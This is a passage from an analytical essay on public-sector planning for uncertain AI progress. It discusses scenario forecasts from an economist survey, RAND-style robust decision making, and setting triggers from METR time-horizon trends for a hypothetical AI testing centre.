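The same sum works for averages. For the economists, it is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or 2.47%, close to their overall forecast of 2.5%. This is only a rough check, because the growth figures are medians across people and the sum is strictly valid only for the averages of one person's beliefs. Still, the economists' overall forecast seems consistent with their forecasts for each scenario.

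The public was less consistent. For growth up to 2030, 106 of the 401 members of the public gave an overall forecast outside the range of their three scenario forecasts, which can't be right if one of the scenarios has to happen. Karger and colleagues left those forecasts out. They also left out three of the 69 economists, after giving the experts a chance to correct their answers. A ministry that runs this exercise with its own officials will probably need a similar check.

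A planner can use the recombined forecast to see where a risk comes from. The economists' 90th percentile for overall growth is 4.0%, so they give growth above 4% a 10% chance. In the rapid scenario, that chance is about 34%, if the upper half of their range follows a bell curve. The rapid scenario has a 14% probability, so it contributes 0.14 × 34%, or about 4.8 of the 10 percentage points. A tax authority that planned only for moderate progress, the most likely scenario, would miss much of the chance of very high growth.

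Readers who disagree about the pace of AI can also replace the probabilities and keep the economists' other figures. When a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist put the probability of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main study. The two groups' growth forecasts hardly differed. Even someone who was certain of rapid progress but accepted the economists' other figures would forecast growth of only 3.3%.

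This last figure suggests that the scenarios don't separate economic futures very well. Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts into the part between scenarios and the part within them. Only 5.1% was between scenarios. If the economists learned that rapid progress will not happen, the standard deviation of their growth forecast would fall from 1.49 points to 1.36.

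The 5.1% is probably a little low. Karger and colleagues had no separate ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and compared the result with the rapid one. Recalculating from the medians with all three scenarios separate gives about 8.5%, which is still small. A finance ministry would learn little about growth from knowing which scenario it was in, and a plan with one growth rate for each scenario would hide most of the uncertainty. The scenarios are more useful to the testing ministry because they describe AI capability, which is what it has to plan for.

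The study also used this method to ask what the economists disagree about. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and only slightly over whether it will arrive. They acknowledge that two people could both answer "rapid" while imagining different things. For example, one might expect AI to barely pass the boundary between moderate and rapid, while the other might expect it to go far beyond. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI.

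### Starting from the plan's failures

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts model the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, mark every run in which it misses its goals, and search for the simplest conditions that describe most of the failures. Those conditions become the scenarios. The analysts then revise the plan to meet its goals under those conditions and repeat the search. They consider probabilities last, asking how likely the failure conditions would have to be for another plan to be the better choice.

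The testing centre needs no computer search, because its model has a single formula. Each capacity has its own breaking point.

| Longest task the centre can test | The plan fails if the horizon doubles faster than once every | Chance of failure with a median of 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | 7.5 months | 57% |
| Two working months | 6.7 months | 45% |
| Twelve working months | 5.3 months | 23% |

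An analyst can fill in the middle column without an opinion on how fast AI will improve, then compare it with the evidence. The slow end of METR's interval for the recent doubling time is only 5.2 months. All three plans fail if the recent pace continues, so the ministry doesn't need to settle whether the doubling time is four months or five. Raising the maximum task length is also a poor way to reduce the risk, since a twelvefold increase cuts the chance of failure only from 57% to 23%.

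The breaking points are also uncertain. If METR's human completion times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the breaking point for the one-month centre moves to somewhere between 6.5 and 8.7 months. That shift would matter if the recent doubling time were seven months, but it doesn't matter at four months.

The search also produces different scenarios from the ministry's original three. In Steady Climb, the horizon doubles every seven months, and the one-month centre already fails. Whether the future is Steady Climb or Take-off therefore makes no difference to that plan, although most arguments about AI timelines are about this question. A law that keeps testers away from unreleased models would make the centre fail however fast the horizon grows. The useful branches for this plan are fast growth, meaning a doubling time of 7.5 months or less, and no access.

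The method can find only the failures that its model includes. If the analysts hadn't thought to include demand for certificates, no number of runs would reveal the court ruling on state certificates. Analysts also have to decide what counts as failure, and a cutoff of 167 hours counts a horizon of 170 hours as a failure even though it is only slightly longer. When many factors interact, the conditions for failure can become too complicated to describe as a scenario.

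### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues take a similar attitude to forecasts of AGI in their report for RAND. They advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". In their view, forecasts should help planners find futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are hard to cope with, especially those nobody has prepared for, and debating exact probabilities matters less. They compare this to defence planning, where governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think it unlikely.

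They add that planning for harder futures often yields tools that also work in easier ones, and they warn against settling on futures that feel comfortable and probable. The ministry's right to inspect unreleased models is one such tool, since it costs little and helps at any speed of progress. Testing capacity is an exception, because a centre built for twelve-month tasks would stand mostly idle in the Plateau scenario.

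To avoid committing too early, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observable events or measurements, called triggers, will lead them to revise a plan. For example, planners would revise plans that assume AGI is far away if AI completed software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also think the evidence planners use should depend on the policy. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, support for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, and spending on innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

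### Setting a trigger

A trigger lets the ministry watch a continuous trend and still prepare separate responses. But it has to come early enough for the response to work. If the centre needs *L* months to expand beyond a capacity of *C* hours, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the ministry should place the order when the horizon reaches

*C* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

| Doubling time | Horizon at which to order an expansion that takes 12 months |
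| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 51 hours |
| 4 months | 21 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours |

Here the capacity is again 167 hours. Suppose the ministry adopted RAND's example and waited to start building until AI could complete two-week projects, or 80 hours of work. It would have about seven months' notice if the horizon doubled every seven months, and just over four if it doubled every four. Either way, the expansion would arrive too late. Sarma and colleagues offer the example as a reason to rethink assumptions, not as a signal to start building, so the problem is the ministry's use of it as a trigger.

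Measurement is a bigger obstacle. METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can currently tell whether a model's horizon has reached 21, 51 or 80 hours. Even in the reliable range, the result for one model can be wrong by a factor of 2.5. At a four-month doubling time, a trigger based on a single result could therefore go off about five months early or late.

The ministry could instead base its trigger on the doubling time, which forecasters estimate from many models at once. For the one-month centre, the natural value is the breaking point of 7.5 months. METR's current fit is well below that, so the ministry should already be replacing its plan. A trigger based on automated AI research would be harder to use, because only the companies have the data. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to monitor such research in a standard way, but expect individual ones to hesitate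 for fear of competitors and regulators. Without an agreement to share the results, outsiders would have to guess whether the 50% line had been crossed.

Triggers also need frequent checks. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

### Ranking what to pay for

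Critics of planning without probabilities object that it gives planners no way to rank spending. Every scenario may deserve preparation, but the budget won't cover all of them. Suppose the ministry has £10 million and two proposals. One would prevent £200 million of harm in Take-off, the other would prevent £50 million in Steady Climb, and neither would do anything in other scenarios. The scenario descriptions alone aren't enough to choose between the two proposals.

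The comparison with defence doesn't answer the objection, because defence planners rely on likelihood too. They plan for a war over Taiwan despite its low probability because the harm would be so great, so they are already roughly multiplying probability by harm. They also need some sense of likelihood to decide which disasters to leave out, since unlikely ones are easy to invent.

Planners who decline to give odds still assume some when they set a budget. *Polyscene*, which generates scenarios by computer, treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. This is sensible for a search because it gives familiar futures no advantage over strange ones. A budget officer who did the same when allocating money would be assuming that Take-off and Steady Climb are equally likely, and would fund the Take-off proposal because it prevents four times as much harm.

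However, the ministry only needs to judge whether Take-off is more than a quarter as likely as Steady Climb. If it is more, the Take-off proposal is better, and if it is less, the other proposal is better. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave rapid progress 14.0% and moderate progress 47.4%, a ratio of 0.30. If those scenarios are a fair match for the ministry's, the Take-off proposal is narrowly better. But a quarter of the economists gave rapid progress 6.7% or less, and with 47.4% for moderate progress the ratio would be at most 0.14. The ministry would then fund the other proposal. Experts disagree about this judgement, but the officials can at least see that their choice depends on it.

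Sarma and colleagues don't claim that forecasts alone should decide such questions. Two officials could accept the same forecast and choose differently because they care about different harms or tolerate different risks. To make forecasts more useful for choosing, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how outcomes would change under different policies. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a given action would raise or lower that chance.

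Karger and colleagues asked how each of six policies would change growth and the share of adults in the labour force, both overall and if AI progress is rapid. The economists' median forecast was that a retraining scheme worth up to $25,000 a year per displaced worker would raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point overall and by one point with rapid progress. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation substantially in both cases. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the forecast drop with rapid progress was two points.

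A labour ministry that cared only about participation would prefer retraining to a basic income however likely it thought rapid AI progress was. But it would need to estimate that likelihood to decide how much to spend on retraining, because the expected benefit doubles in the rapid scenario. Similarly, the testing ministry can ask for access to unreleased models now, but it can't decide how large a testing centre to build without judging how likely the faster speeds are.
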